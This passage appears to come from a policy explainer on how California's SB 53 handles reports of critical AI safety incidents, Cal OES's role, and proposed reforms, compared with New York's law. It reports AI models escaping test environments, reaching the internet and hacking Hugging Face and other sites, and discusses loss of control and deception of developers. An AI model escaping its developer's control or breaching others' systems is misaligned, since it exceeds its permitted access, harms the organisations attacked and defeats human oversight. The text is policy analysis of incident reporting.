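Every frontier developer must report these incidents, whatever its revenue, but only large developers can be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so. Members of the public may also report incidents.

The reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The law does not require the form to ask what caused the incident or what the company has done to prevent another. Cal OES could perhaps add these questions, since the required items are a minimum. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

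The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority could be Cal OES but doesn't have to be. Summaries of the law often conflate the two deadlines. For example, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists both without mentioning that the reports may go to different places, so a reader could easily assume that Cal OES receives the urgent warnings too.

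The 24-hour rule also applies only after a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that thieves have taken a model's weights and plan to use them in an attack tomorrow, but nobody has been harmed yet, this rule does not require a warning, though another law might.

### What Cal OES does with a report

Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. The section does not define what a review involves, and it gives Cal OES no power to demand records, question staff or order a company to fix anything.

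Cal OES and the Attorney General may each pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list of recipients does not include other developers, whose models might have the same weakness.

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a public records request. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain little if developers have reported very few incidents.

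Large developers must send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to Cal OES in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. They matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and during that time outsiders have little other information about it. But the law does not entitle Cal OES to the full assessments.

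Cal OES can also let developers follow federal reporting rules instead of California's. It would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document with standards at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer could then declare that it would comply with the federal standard, and breaking that standard would violate California law. The federal rule would not have to require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports directly.

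There may not yet be a federal reporting scheme that meets these conditions, but federal officials have started work on one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Such guidance could qualify, since SB 53 accepts guidance documents, but only if its reporting standards were strict enough.

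### The portal and the people behind it

Cal OES links to the reporting portal from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which is in the cybersecurity centre's section of the website. The portal accepts both incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal risk.

There appear to be no public figures for how many reports Cal OES has received, how many people review them, or what the work costs. At least one specialist, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. He helped write a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 while at the University of Oxford.

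*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. On this view, Cal OES should do more than collect forms. The paper lists how to "triage information about AI incidents" among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The paper's summary does not assess whether Cal OES has the staff or skills for this.

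The study's writers know the subject well but are not outsiders. Scott Singer, the lead writer, helped write the Working Group report that first set out the "trust but verify" approach, and his co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which has to file reports with Cal OES. Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES, was on the study's advisory group.

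### Testing the definition on the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September.

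Assuming that the models were large enough to count as frontier models, the incident compares with the four parts of the definition as follows:

| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the OpenAI incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, causing death or injury | No. There was no reported death or injury. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Only in part. The models carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
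| Loss of control, causing death or injury | Only in part. OpenAI lost control of the models, but without physical harm to anyone. |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, but officials said the incident fell below the threshold. |

The fourth kind is the hardest to rule out because it does not require an injury. A model that escapes through a flaw in its test environment has not necessarily deceived anyone, so whether the incident qualifies depends heavily on how these models got out. The exception for evaluations may not have helped OpenAI. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) described the exercise as a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards, and a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. But the behaviour would also have to show a materially higher risk of mass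 casualties or enormous damage. An escape followed by a successful hack is some evidence of that, though reasonable people could disagree about how much. Fischer and Presta cautiously conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

The July 2025 text of SB 53 still covered loss of control that damaged only property, so it might have applied to the incident if the hack qualified as property damage. When Newsom signed the bill, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened it.

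OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The second change looks more important, because SB 53 already covers at least some incidents before a model's release, since the form asks about internal use. The main obstacle in July was the lack of physical harm, and OpenAI's wording would remove that obstacle.

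In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that Wiener blamed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and said he should have signed that bill. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that this ignored SB 53, which Wiener had also written and which lawmakers could update as threats changed.

Both arguments have a weakness. SB 1047 did not require that anyone be harmed, so it was more likely to cover the hack, but OpenAI could have disputed that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. As for Gallegos's reply, SB 53's process for regular updates doesn't cover this problem. The Department of Technology advises lawmakers each year on which models and developers the law covers, not on what counts as a critical safety incident.

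### The definition and the agency

The OpenAI incident exposed a failure in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. It provides very little evidence about Cal OES, because the state's position was that the company had no duty to report. The Attorney General or a new AI office would have had the same problem under that definition. Cal OES cannot widen the definition itself, although the Working Group had suggested that lawmakers consider giving the receiving agency that power.

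Mission Local listed other incidents in 2026 that SB 53 did not cover: breaches by Anthropic and Meta models, and an earlier case in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Fischer and Presta recount that when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company took a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. California at least had a portal for reports and an office with a duty to read them, but it did not require developers to report this sort of incident.

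A better definition would still leave gaps in Cal OES's powers. When OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, even though it was unclear whether EU law required a report. Section 22757.13 gives Cal OES no comparable power. If Cal OES received a vague report and suspected that the developer had left something out, it could not use that section to make the company answer.

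In a brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would fix much of what is wrong with the definition of a reportable incident. He also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a pilot of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These measures would make the reports more useful to whoever receives them, but the investigations would need funding.

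### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Governor Newsom responded on 18 September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave GovOps until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. The recommendations were to include updating the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

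In the order, Newsom also asked about placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, having them verify the companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Some of these ideas came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, noted that the recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session, which Newsom had raised as a possibility the day before.

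Newsom treated the problem as one of definition, and his order did not address whether Cal OES was the right office to receive the reports. But it put the review under GovOps, which was already responsible for carrying out two new laws on independent AI auditors. SB 1047 would have placed its AI oversight board in GovOps, so the agency is now gaining some of the work that Wiener intended for it.

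Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, set baseline state safety standards and require independent testing. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement's list of proposals does not name a new recipient for incident reports. Because these are recommendations, Cal OES continues to receive the reports and the existing definition applies until the Legislature changes the law.

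The changes could make Cal OES's job much harder. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. If developers had to report all of these, Cal OES would need people who could tell a minor escape from a dangerous one. If the state had the power to shut a model down, a report filed within the 15-day deadline might arrive too late for an order to help. Lawmakers would have to shorten the deadline or rely on the 24-hour warning, which may go to another agency.

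### New York's choice

The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have sent incident reports to the state's Attorney General and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the closest equivalent of Cal OES. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that lawmakers would revise it, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the new wording would largely follow California's.

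New York chose a different kind of agency from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul announced that a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, would oversee frontier developers. The department already requires the companies it supervises to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience both receiving incident reports and regulating companies.

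New York's revised act takes effect at the start of 2027 and gives AI developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. But Fischer and Presta found that the act defines an incident essentially as SB 53 does, so a hack like the one in July would probably fall outside that law too.
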